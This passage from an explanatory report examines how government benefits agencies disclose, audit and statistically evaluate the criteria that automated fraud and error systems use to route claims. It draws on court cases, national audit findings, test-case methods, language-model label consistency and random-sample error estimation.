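The missing answers on the form include how often DWP uses the model, the model's name, version and architecture, and almost everything about the data used to develop it. DWP discloses little about the criteria beyond the fact that the inputs are "features using claim characteristics" and that the model learned from the outcomes of past advances. The form gives more detail about safeguards.

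Secrecy may be justified for some of the 17 fields. A detailed description of the training data could hint at what the model looks for. Details of data storage could help a hacker, although that is a security risk rather than a way to cheat on a claim. It is much harder to see how a fraudster would use a version number or a statement about how complete the data were. Other people need to know this, because gaps in the data on past cases can lead to false referrals. DWP gives the same reason for every field, so readers can't tell which omissions it has considered carefully.

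In the form's appeals section, DWP explains only that claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way. The section gives no route for contesting a redaction. Someone who wants a missing answer has to make a separate freedom of information request. If DWP refuses, the requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

Currie and Spring studied 51 freedom of information requests to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about automated fraud and error detection, made from 2018 onwards through the website WhatDoTheyKnow. DWP fully answered seven, partly answered 24, refused 16 and said it didn't hold the information for the other four. The requests produced 44 internal documents, which Currie and Spring combined with public reports to reconstruct what DWP was doing.

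They identified two main methods: matching claimants' records against data from bodies such as the Land Registry, the tax authority and the Student Loans Company, and scoring claims with trained models. Besides the advances model, DWP had developed models for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared savings, all at the pilot stage when people asked about them. DWP also told one requester that it set no timescale for caseworkers to review a flagged claim.

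DWP's answers depended heavily on who asked and how persistent they were. It refused two people the data protection assessment for the advances model but gave it to two others after they complained to the ICO. It also refused requests for the February 2024 fairness analysis before releasing a redacted copy to someone else later that year. Both documents ended up on a public website where any fraudster could read them, so refusing them to other people did nothing to prevent cheating.

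DWP also cited section 31 when it refused to disclose the advances model's error rate, although the argument about cheating doesn't cover error rates. Currie and Spring's sample leaves out requests made by other routes, so the exact proportions may not be typical, but the inconsistent treatment of the same documents is still clear.

### What courts have required

#### SyRI

The Dutch government withheld the criteria used by its SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie) from the court that was judging them. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to look for benefit, tax and labour-law violations. It gave people points for each risk indicator and marked those above a cutoff as potential hits. After a further check, the labour inspectorate could submit a "risk report", which could stay on file for two years.

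Privacy and civil rights groups sued over SyRI. The government told The Hague District Court (2020) that the system was only a simple decision tree comparing existing facts, but it wouldn't disclose the indicators or the model because people might adjust their behaviour. The court said it couldn't check the government's description.

The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to use such a system, and that risk profiles weren't unlawful in themselves. But the law allowed the use of very large amounts of personal data with too few safeguards, and it didn't require anyone to tell people that a risk report about them existed. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report.

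Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in areas it considered problem districts. The court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and people with a migration background, though it didn't find that this bias had occurred. The government pointed to a human check for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient, partly because the method of final selection was also secret.

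The judgment doesn't prohibit all secret criteria. The court left open whether other legal safeguards could compensate for a lack of public insight, and it criticised the absence of an independent review before each project. It also declined to order the government to disclose the model, noting that a separate administrative procedure was available, so the groups won without seeing the criteria.

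#### BOSCO

Spain's highest court ordered disclosure in a case about help with electricity bills. The free software organisation FSFE (2026) traces the subsidy to a 2009 law intended to help an estimated 5 million households. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the rules and required existing recipients to register again by the end of 2018. Software called BOSCO checked whether they qualified.

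Civio (2025), the foundation that brought the case, first asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council gave it access to the technical specification, test results and other documents about how BOSCO worked, but not to the code. Two lower courts agreed with the council, citing intellectual property and evidence from a government technology official that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses. An attacker might then reach connected databases containing tax records or information about disability and gender-based violence.

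Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It recognised a principle of "algorithmic transparency", under which public bodies that automate decisions must give people enough information to understand basically how the system works, which may include the source code. The court considered this need greater when software decides on social rights for people who need protection. Agencies can ask for exceptions, but the court requires them to be justified and proportionate in the particular case.

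The code matters because a specification describes what the program should do, which may differ from what it does. A specification might correctly state the income limit for a family of four while the program counts only three of the family's members. Civio told the court that it wanted at least the part of the code that made the decision, so that it could check whether the code contained the criteria in the law.

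The case for openness is easier to make for BOSCO than for a fraud model, because BOSCO applied eligibility rules that were already public, and reading them in code wouldn't help anyone cheat. A trained model's code might also reveal very little on its own, because the criteria are largely in the weights. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law article, argues that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations because both settle decisions in advance. This is convincing for a rule that decides who gets a subsidy, but less so for one that decides whom to check, since governments publish tax law but not how they choose whom to audit.

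#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In a 2025 case, the CJEU considered what explanation she should receive. Lawyers Week's *CJEU. C-203/22* reports that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm to meet this duty. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles, with closed proceedings available when trade secrets prevent disclosure.

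This is a sensible standard for claimants. A logistic regression formula would be useless to the cashier, but if the agency told her that it had divided a three-month wage total by three and compared the result with October, she could see the problem at once.

Ropes & Gray's *Computer says no* notes that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions with significant effects. Many referrals probably fall outside it, so a claimant may be entitled to an explanation of an automatic refusal but not of the label that delayed her case.

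### Arkansas's unexplained algorithm

An agency can't give claimants a useful explanation if its own staff don't understand the criteria. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled and older people received through Medicaid, and thousands of them lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. The state also hadn't projected the size of the cuts.

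De Liban eventually worked out the algorithm himself and concluded that parts of it made no sense for assessing someone's need for care. This account comes from the winning side's lawyer, but it points to a basic failure. A nurse might see that a man's condition hadn't improved, but she couldn't tell him which answer had reduced his hours, so he couldn't know whether to correct that answer or challenge the rule.

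Even an agency that buys its software from a vendor should be able to take a few real cases, trace the inputs through to the labels, and describe the result in words a claimant would understand. If it needs the vendor's help to do this, it isn't ready to write to claimants and probably isn't ready to use the system.

### Whether access to evidence changes outcomes

Even a clear explanation may not help a claimant who can't check it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 disputes over algorithms in areas such as employment, housing, credit and public benefits. People with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), compared with one of 11 for people without access (9%). In four cases, people got a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four failed.

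Thirty of the cases are listed under government benefits. Counting them by access and outcome gives this picture:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only three resolved cases had no access, so the table is less decisive than it looks. It also lists SyRI as a case with full access, although the government never disclosed the model. If SyRI is counted as a case without access, people without access succeeded in two of four cases. At least five of the 30 cases weren't about benefits, including two about the UK Post Office's accounting software and one about school exam grades.

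More fundamentally, a strong case can produce both access and success. Lawyers may turn down clients who can't get evidence, and judges may order disclosure when they already think a claim has merit. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and doesn't claim that access causes success. The study is therefore better evidence that people rarely win without access than that access would help them win. Another limitation is that one person coded all the cases.

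Stewart proposes letting people test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. They could make up to 50 queries, without seeing how the system works internally. The cashier could replace the quarterly average with her October wages and see that the flag disappears.

Stewart argues, plausibly, that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated model, but a simple rule can be worked out with far fewer. Someone who halved the range of possible answers each time could locate the 10% threshold to within a percentage point in about seven queries. For fraud detection, Stewart suggests that licensed representatives or regulators do the testing instead, which would suit a benefits agency's risk rules better.

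The proposed right also applies only after an adverse decision, so the disabled man whose claim succeeded after eight weeks would still have no way to test the label that delayed it.

### A notice for the cashier

A short letter at the time of the referral would help people in his position more than a right that begins after a refusal. Suppose the cashier applied on 3 November. The agency could write:

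> Our computer system sent your SNAP application to a caseworker because your October payslips show $1,450, while your employer's records show an average of $1,800 a month from July to September. This often happens when work hours change. We have not made a decision. Please call 555-0100 by 14 November to explain the difference or correct a figure. If you have not heard from us by 3 December, please ask for a supervisor.

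| Part of the notice | What it does for her |
|---|---|
| The computer system and the caseworker | Tells her that software routed the case and a person will look at it |
| The two amounts | Lets her check both against her own papers |
| The months | Shows her why two correct figures can differ |
| "This often happens when hours change" | Makes clear that the agency isn't accusing her of fraud |
| "We have not made a decision" | Discourages her from giving up on the application |
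| The phone number and first date | Lets her supply the explanation that the software lacks |
| "Correct a figure" | Covers the possibility that her employer's record is wrong |
| The supervisor and second date | Gives her someone to contact if the case passes SNAP's usual 30-day limit |

The agency should say that something "often happens" only if its own reviews support this. It can leave out the 10% threshold because the claimant doesn't need it to explain the difference.

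A referral from a fraud score is harder to explain without revealing a sensitive criterion. The agency can still tell the claimant that it has selected her application for a check, what documents to have ready and when to expect an answer. It should send the same letter to people in the random control sample. If only flagged claimants got it, a claimant who mentioned the letter could reveal her label to a caseworker who wasn't supposed to know it.

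## Examining the criteria themselves

An agency can write the cashier's letter only if someone there knows that the 10% income rule exists, what it compares and why. The agency can find this out for every criterion before a system goes live, when a bad rule is still easy to remove, because doing so doesn't require data on which labels turned out to be right.

### Listing every criterion

The audit starts with a list of everything that can change a label. The model's inputs and official thresholds are easy to find. Other criteria are in places few people think of as policy, such as a vendor's default settings, a script that cleans the data, a language model's prompt (its written instructions), or a workaround caseworkers use to get past an awkward screen.

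For each entry, the agency records the purpose, legal basis, source, owner and date of last change. Part of a SNAP office's list might look like this:

| Criterion | Purpose | Legal basis | Source | Owner | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer if two income figures differ by more than 10% | Find misreported wages | Duty to verify income | Vendor default | Nobody | At launch |
| Divide quarterly wages by three | Compare them with monthly payslips | None recorded | Data-cleaning script | IT department | 2021 |
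| Refer scores above 0.62 | Match referrals to staff | None recorded | Operations manager | Operations manager | Last week |
| "Treat unclear documents as high risk" | Unknown | None recorded | Prompt | Contractor | Unknown |
| Enter 0 when weekly hours vary | Get past a required field | None | Caseworkers' habit | Nobody | Unknown |

The gaps are themselves findings. Nobody at this office chose 10%, and nobody is responsible for asking whether 15% would be better. The habit in the last row seems harmless, but a model that uses the field will treat a shop worker with irregular hours as unemployed. The habit isn't in any manual, so the auditor has to sit with caseworkers as well as export the live settings.

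A public register of algorithms is much less detailed. An inventory sent to the lower house of the Dutch parliament lists four algorithms in one category at the employee insurance agency UWV, two of them for selection. Rotterdam's old welfare model had 315 inputs, so a single register entry can cover hundreds of criteria.

### A five-year window that nobody chose

A UK audit completed in June 2026 shows why the owner and the date of last change matter. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines how HMRC looked for claimants who had moved abroad.

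The criterion was an absence from the UK of at least 12 weeks, according to airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Such an absence is clearly relevant to entitlement, but the data record intended journeys, so a cancelled holiday can look like a departure. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed people who evidently still worked in the UK. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

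Three things changed before the first full rollout in August 2025. HMRC dropped the early payroll check because its experienced staff weren't available and it thought the check too complicated for temporary ones. For travel to most European countries, it gave people a 14-page form with 73 questions. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months, which nobody at HMRC had planned. HMRC didn't notice until the rollout had begun, because the share of matching records had stayed about the same. The longer window made it more likely that HMRC would question a mother about an absence that ended before her child was born.

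HMRC stopped each claimant's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. By October it had done this to 23,794 people.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Removed after a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Not yet settled | 0% | 3% |

The drop from 54% to 38% may exaggerate the decline in accuracy, because HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which probably lowered the standard of proof. Moving the payroll check did clearer harm. In the pilot, the people the check removed never lost a payment, but in the rollout all 5,327 of them did. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments stopped, a figure that seems to exclude this group. Including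 them brings the total to 14,156.

HMRC had expected a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people. But no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and staff agreed at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment, to drop the payroll check and lengthen the form. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit didn't cover how HMRC handled the matches.

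HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys, excluded children born after the absence, and gave claimants at least a month to reply before stopping any payments. HMRC has since told MPs that the checks are a "controlled business-as-usual process". Keeping the criterion was reasonable, since HMRC estimates that even the troubled first rollout saved £60 million.

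### Questions for each criterion

Once the list is complete, the agency can ask whether each criterion is relevant to a person's entitlement or to the work their case requires. An income close to the limit may be relevant to both, unlike the number of emails someone has sent to the office, which is relevant to neither.

An audit should also ask whether the data are accurate for everyone. Airline data can mislead when people in Northern Ireland fly out of Belfast and come home by road through the Republic of Ireland, because the data record only their departure. Even when the data are accurate, a criterion can act as a proxy for a protected trait. For example, the length of someone's wage history can be a proxy for nationality.

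A staff member should then try to explain the criterion in a sentence addressed to a claimant it affects. If the agency wouldn't send that sentence, it shouldn't use the criterion.

El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, considered similar questions for 17 criteria from Rotterdam's model, which the city used to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. They formed a committee of academics, ombudsman staff and a city politician for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. Their advice isn't binding. They accepted six of the criteria and rejected 11, including these:

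| Criterion | Advice | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an appointment without notice | Accept | Suggests that the person isn't cooperating |
| Age | Accept | A fixed trait, but cities already exempt people over pension age |
| Low literacy | Reject | Can stand in for ethnic origin |
| Postcode | Reject | Can stand in for ethnic origin |
| Assertiveness | Reject | Depends on an official's opinion |
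| Sector of work experience | Reject | The job market changes from year to year |
| Sees a psychologist | Reject | The law may prohibit the use of mental health data |

The committee assumed that re-examination was a strict and stressful check. El Aazani and colleagues would allow more criteria if the city used re-examination to help people correct mistakes. Low literacy, for example, could then identify people who need help with a form. An agency therefore has to record what happens after a case is labelled before it can judge the criterion.

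Some of the accepted criteria need more scrutiny than the summary suggests. The committee accepted missed appointments and the number of reminders someone needs before sending in documents. But a person who can't read the city's letters will need more reminders and may miss more appointments, so these criteria can bring low literacy back into the model. A city could reduce the problem by counting a missed appointment only after a staff member has spoken to the person about it.

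The committee also objected to Rotterdam's method, XGBoost, which combines the results of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. It thought a city couldn't give a resident a meaningful reason for a selection made this way. It recommended using simpler methods and sending letters that name the criteria. It also recommended random samples and regular changes to the profile so that the city doesn't keep choosing the same people.

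Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in social security. Under such a ban, an agency would still need rules for which documents to verify and when two records differ enough to matter, and it could ask the same questions about those rules.

### Working one criterion through

Suppose the list includes the criterion "income varies by more than 20% between months", and its purpose is "reduce payment errors". That is a legitimate aim, because a benefit based on one month's income may be wrong if the next month's income is very different.

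The wording is ambiguous, however. An increase from $1,450 to $1,760 is 21% of the earlier month's amount, while a decrease from $1,760 to $1,450 is 18%. If the software always divides by the earlier month's amount, it will send someone who gains hours to review but not someone who loses the same number.

The timing of paydays causes a bigger problem. A cleaner who earns $700 every two weeks has two paydays in most months, totalling $1,400, and three in the others, totalling $2,100. Her income appears to rise by 50% although her wage hasn't changed. Someone who earns $350 every week has either four or five paydays a month, a difference of 25%. Colleagues who receive the same yearly pay in 12 equal instalments never trigger the rule.

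A percentage is also a poor guide to how much money is at stake. A drop from $200 to $150 triggers the rule, but a rise from $2,600 to $3,000 doesn't, even though the dollar change is eight times as large.

The rule will therefore refer many hourly and seasonal workers, self-employed people, and disabled people who work when their health allows. Someone who hides a second job can avoid referral by reporting the same wage every month. The agency would also have to tell the cleaner that it is checking her because October had three paydays.

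A narrower rule would first use each person's pay schedule to calculate a standard monthly income. It would refer a case only if the remaining change could alter the benefit by more than $50 a month or take the household over the income limit, and only if the payslips on file didn't explain it. The caseworker would start with a phone call, and any existing payments would continue.

The agency can compare the two rules on 1,000 recent applications without knowing which ones contain errors. The results might be:

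| | Applications |
|---|---|
| Referred by the 20% rule | 340 |
| Dropped because only the number of paydays changed | 150 |
| Dropped because the change was too small to matter | 90 |
| Dropped because the payslips explained the change | 60 |
| Added because a change under 20% could affect the benefit | 15 |
| Referred by the narrower rule | 55 |

The new rule would spare 300 households a review and leave caseworkers more time for the other 55. Some of the 300 files might still contain mistakes, but the agency would know that the old rule had given it little reason to suspect them.

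### Test cases

Once the agency has settled on the criteria, an auditor can use made-up applications to test whether the software applies them correctly. The simplest test uses two applications that differ in one fact. For example, both could describe a cleaner with the same yearly wage, one paid every two weeks and the other monthly. If only the first goes to review, the pay schedule is the cause.

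Changing only the applicant's nationality won't reveal discrimination if the system doesn't use nationality as an input. The auditor also has to change facts that often correlate with nationality, such as whether the applicant has eight or twelve months of wage records.

Lighthouse Reports used a broader version of this method in Rotterdam. Its journalists interviewed people who had been through fraud investigations, built typical profiles from the interviews, and ran them through the city's model. A mother struggling financially had one of the highest-risk profiles. Such profiles differ in many facts at once, so they are better for identifying who is at risk of investigation than which criterion is responsible.

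Testing cases just above and below a threshold can reveal errors in the arithmetic. If the cashier's wage record shows $1,800 a month, the 10% rule should pass a form that shows $1,625 and refer one that shows $1,615. If it refers both, the software may be dividing by the amount on the form, which makes the difference for the $1,625 form 10.8% instead of 9.7%. The auditor should also record when each application is paid. If one is paid the next day and the other in six weeks, the agency has to justify that delay for a $10 difference in reported income.

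For harder files, two experienced caseworkers can separately decide on the correct route before anyone runs the software, and then discuss any disagreements. If they still can't agree, the file isn't a fair test of the software, but their disagreement shows that the agency needs a clearer policy.

A single test case with a mother over the Medicaid income limit and two children under it would probably have exposed the household error that affected 29 states. HMRC could have found the problem with its five-year window by sending the Home Office the details of an invented claimant who spent 2021 abroad and had her first baby in 2024.

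The agency should keep these cases and run them again after every change, including vendor updates. It shouldn't report the share that pass as the system's accuracy, because the auditor chose the cases to be difficult or to reveal a particular fault.

### Tests for language models

A language model needs additional tests because it can give the same file different labels on different runs. If the model has probability q of referring a file on each run, two runs will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This is about 10% at q = 0.05 and 50% at q = 0.5, where the applicant is as likely to be referred as not. Running each test file ten times will help the auditor find files whose labels vary.

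The auditor should also reword documents without changing the facts. A landlord might write "Rent: $900, due on the 1st" or "she gives me nine hundred at the start of each month", and both versions should get the same label. For translated documents, a professional translator should check that the amounts, dates and meaning match, because a translation error may change the label.

The number of changed labels an agency can accept depends on what the label does. If an agency receives 100,000 applications a year and 2% of labels change between runs, a second run would route 2,000 households differently. That may be tolerable if a referral delays payment by a day. If the label can lead to an automatic refusal, even one unexplained change in the test set is a good reason to postpone the launch. A small test can't rule out a low rate of change. If the auditor tests 300 randomly chosen files and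 no labels change, the true rate could still be about 1%.

The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose the auditor runs 200 English files twice, and four labels change, two in each direction. After translation into Spanish, 18 labels differ from the first run, and 16 of those files move from the fast track to full review. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split this uneven would occur about once in 760 tests. The agency shouldn't launch a system with this result, even if its overall rate of change looks small because few applicants submit documents in Spanish.

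A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass every repeated run, so the test set also needs files with agreed answers.

### Who can audit, and with what access

An internal team can start earliest, but it may struggle to criticise its own managers. HMRC's internal auditors identified the lack of a responsible owner in December 2025, after thousands of eligible people had lost payments. Outsiders are more independent but usually have less access.

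| Auditor | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Live settings, prompts, change logs and caseworkers | Depends on the managers it examines |
| National audit office | The same, plus contracts and records of who approved changes | Often arrives after the launch |
| Regulator | Complaints, and the criteria and labels relevant to its law | May cover only privacy or only discrimination |
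| Outside researchers | A test copy, the names of the inputs and anonymised cases | Often depend on the agency's cooperation |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. Six of the organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The bodies that handle housing benefit and state pensions had weak IT controls. An agency can't rely on its list of criteria if it doesn't know who can change a threshold.

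Outside researchers often get only part of what they need. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, the family benefits agency gave *Le Monde* source code but had replaced most input names with labels such as "variable_1". A researcher could check the arithmetic but couldn't tell whether an input stood in for disability. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* examines this problem with simulated audits and concludes that low access can prevent an audit or limit its impact.

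Privacy law can also keep data on protected groups from auditors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool that looks for signs of bias without such data. The tool can show an auditor which group has unusual results, but she still needs some way to find out who is in it.

#### Contracts with vendors

If the software comes from a vendor, the agency should secure the auditors' access before it signs the contract. The contract should let the agency and its auditors see every default and threshold, run test cases on a copy of the system, and export the reason for each label. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing a model or prompt, and to hand over the records when the contract ends. A vendor may reasonably want to keep its code confidential, but an audit office should still be able to see the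 rules that determine which applications wait.

The Netherlands Court of Audit advises agencies to specify in the contract who is liable for outsourced or purchased algorithms. Two organisations in its 2022 audit had outsourced algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, which handles identity documents rather than benefits, couldn't independently check whether its software judged passport photographs correctly.

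The problem is likely to grow with language models. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint project by 12 national audit offices, found that in most cases governments rely at least partly on outside suppliers for software that processes their languages. It recommends making clear who is responsible for maintenance, monitoring, documentation and updates.

#### The audit offices' shared guidance

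The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have written guidance on auditing machine learning. A summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a catalogue of risks and suggested audits, along with a tool for building questionnaires.

Two of the offices seem to differ on how much technical skill an auditor needs. Beckstrom, writing for the Norwegian office in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, says that highly specialised knowledge isn't always necessary. An auditor can ask whether the project has a clear goal and who will maintain the model after the consultants leave. The National Audit Office, in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, expects auditors to understand common coding languages and use suitable software. A team that includes both kinds of auditor can follow both offices'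 advice. An auditor could see that HMRC's exercise had no owner without reading code, but might need to read code to find the wrong denominator in the 10% rule.

The UK office also warns that developers often focus on a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and legal compliance. The people who will use the model may not tell the developers what they need. A written list of criteria helps with both problems because caseworkers and lawyers can read it before the developers finish.

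The AI Standards Hub dates the guidance *Auditing machine learning algorithms* to November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. A newer article, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, proposes a framework for audit offices that takes language models into account.

### Reasonable criteria that produce bad labels

Criteria that are reasonable one at a time can work badly together. When the cashier's employer cuts her hours, her records no longer match, her income changes from one month to the next, and she reports a change of circumstances. If each fact adds 10 points and the threshold is 25, the cut in hours alone sends her to full review. Auditors can find this with a test case, but only if they think to try that combination.

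Even a thorough set of test cases leaves out much of what happens in a real office. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), warns that an auditor who examines the whole process in its social setting may find that a model is harmful even if it was highly accurate during development.

An auditor also cannot tell from the list whether the criteria find the cases the agency is looking for. Rotterdam collected a huge amount of information about its welfare recipients, including whether they played sports, yet experts told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that the model performed little better than random selection. Removing the sports question would have made the model easier to defend but no better at finding errors. It is also uncertain how well the six criteria that Algorithm Audit's committee accepted identify errors. Missing an appointment is plausibly connected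 to welfare errors, but the city can't know whether the connection is real without also checking people who kept their appointments.

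## Checking labels against what was true

Rotterdam's difficulty with missed appointments applies to every routing criterion, because staff mostly examine the cases that the criteria send them. A fast track can look almost free of errors if nobody checks the cases on it.

### What the records leave out

This is the selective labels problem again, where "labels" means true outcomes rather than the flags on a caseworker's screen. In the standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a criminal court that detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have turned up. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data used to test a new system come from the same decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

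A benefits office can usually calculate precision, the share of referred cases that are faulty, because staff examine every referral, but it can't calculate what share of all faulty cases the tool catches because it doesn't know how many faulty cases went through on the fast track. A claim that a tool finds 70% of errors may only mean that it finds 70% of the errors the agency already knew about.

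Retraining a model on these records can turn an old staffing choice into a lasting difference between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 cases a year, and 5% of the cases in each group contain an error. The office has always reviewed twice as many cases from group A as from group B. Staff pick files at random within each group and catch every error in the files they open.

| | Group A | Group B |
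|---|---|---|
| True errors each year | 500 | 500 |
| Reviews in year 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found in year 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Reviews in year 2, after retraining | 3,000 | 0 |
| Errors found in year 2 | 150 | 0 |

A model that treats unreviewed cases as sound will rate group A as twice as risky. The office reviews the highest scores first, so it spends all 3,000 reviews on group A in the second year. The new records then show 150 errors in group A and none in group B, which seems to confirm the model. All 500 errors in group B stay on the fast track, including any underpayments.

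Dividing errors by reviews instead of by cases would give the correct rate for the first year, 5% in both groups. It wouldn't help in the second year, because the office reviewed no cases from group B. The office's data would stay the same even if a new work rule doubled group B's error rate.

More data of the same kind may not solve this. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Their results suggest that such an insurer can fail to learn the true fraud probabilities, however many claims it investigates, while an insurer that picks some claims at random does learn them. They also found that Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores more where a model is uncertain, can be slow to learn low fraud probabilities. Benefit fraud is rare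 too, so an agency shouldn't assume that an exploration method like this can replace a plain random sample.

### Why reweighting old cases often fails

A statistician might try to repair the old records by giving extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble unreviewed ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such standard corrections often don't work under selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. In the example, one reason is that no group B cases were reviewed, so there are none to give extra weight to.

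Another difficulty is that caseworkers may open an unflagged file for a reason the database doesn't contain, such as the applicant sounding confused on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the person choosing the cases knows more than the data contain, statistics can narrow the answer to a range but may not determine it exactly. An exact estimate requires that recorded facts fully account for the selection and that every kind of case has some chance of review. A random sample meets both conditions by design.

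*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) suggests another way to fill the gap. Where experts consistently make the same decision, that decision can be used in place of the missing outcome. In simulations of child-abuse hotline screening, this approach did best except when the experts shared a bias. That exception matters in benefits because Michigan's investigators, who all used the agency's method, would have agreed with one another about averaged wages.

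### Random samples from both routes

Auditors can check the labels by drawing cases at random from the fast track and from full review, and having experienced staff decide them again. DWP already adds random low-risk requests to the queue for its advances model. Each sampled file needs to include the evidence as it stood when the software labelled the case. Reviewers shouldn't see the label or the original decision, and files from both routes should arrive in one mixed queue.

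A fast-track household shouldn't have to wait for its money because it was randomly selected for review, so the agency can pay first and review afterwards. In many cases the reviewer can tell from the file whether the payment was correct, but some errors don't appear there, so the reviewer also has to phone some households. For example, if a cashier's hours have changed again since she applied, her payment could look correct from the file alone.

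The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for years audited randomly selected tax returns, separately from its audits of suspicious ones. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of random audits at about 15,000 a year. The IRS trains its main risk model only on these random audits, so earlier suspicions don't feed back into the model. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly.

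Henderson and colleagues used IRS data to test how much randomness is necessary. Always choosing the returns with the largest predicted underpayment worked well for finding unpaid tax, but it gave badly biased estimates of how much people underpay overall. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. They also propose a mixed design in which every return has a known chance of selection, and riskier returns have a higher chance. In a benefits office, a case with a one-in-two chance of review would count as two cases in the estimate, and a case with a one-in-50 chance would count as 50. This avoids bias and spares some honest people a review, though the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

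#### A worked example

Suppose software puts 80,000 cases on the fast track and sends 20,000 to full review. The agency samples 1,000 from the fast track and 500 from full review. An error means the eligibility result or the amount was wrong when the software labelled the case, before a caseworker could correct it.

| | Fast track | Full review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
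| Sampled | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors in the sample | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Error rate | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Errors implied | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

A fast-track case is a sixth as likely to contain an error as a referred case, but there are four times as many fast-track cases, so they contain 40% of all errors. The tool therefore catches the other 60%. Its precision is 12%, meaning that 12% of the cases it refers contain an error. It also refers 17,600 of the 96,000 sound cases, a false-referral rate of about 18%. Without the fast-track sample, the agency could have calculated only the precision.

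The overall rate has to reflect the size of each route:

overall error rate = (0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 12%) = 4%

The sample's raw error rate of 5.3% (80 errors in 1,500 cases) overstates the overall rate, because cases sent to full review make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of all cases.

### How certain the estimates are

A different random sample would have contained a different number of errors. For one route, the usual 95% margin is

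margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases in it. On the fast track, the margin is 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 1.1% and 2.9%. That is anywhere from about 900 to 2,300 errors. On full review, the range is about 9% to 15%.

For the overall rate, the agency combines the uncertainty from both routes, using each route's share of cases (w):

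margin = 1.96 × √(w₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + w₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

This gives 4%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. The 40% figure is much less certain, with a range of roughly 28% to 52%. The agency can say that a large share of errors is on the fast track, but not whether that share is more than half.

Turning the formula for one route around gives the sample an agency needs for a chosen margin, m:

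n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

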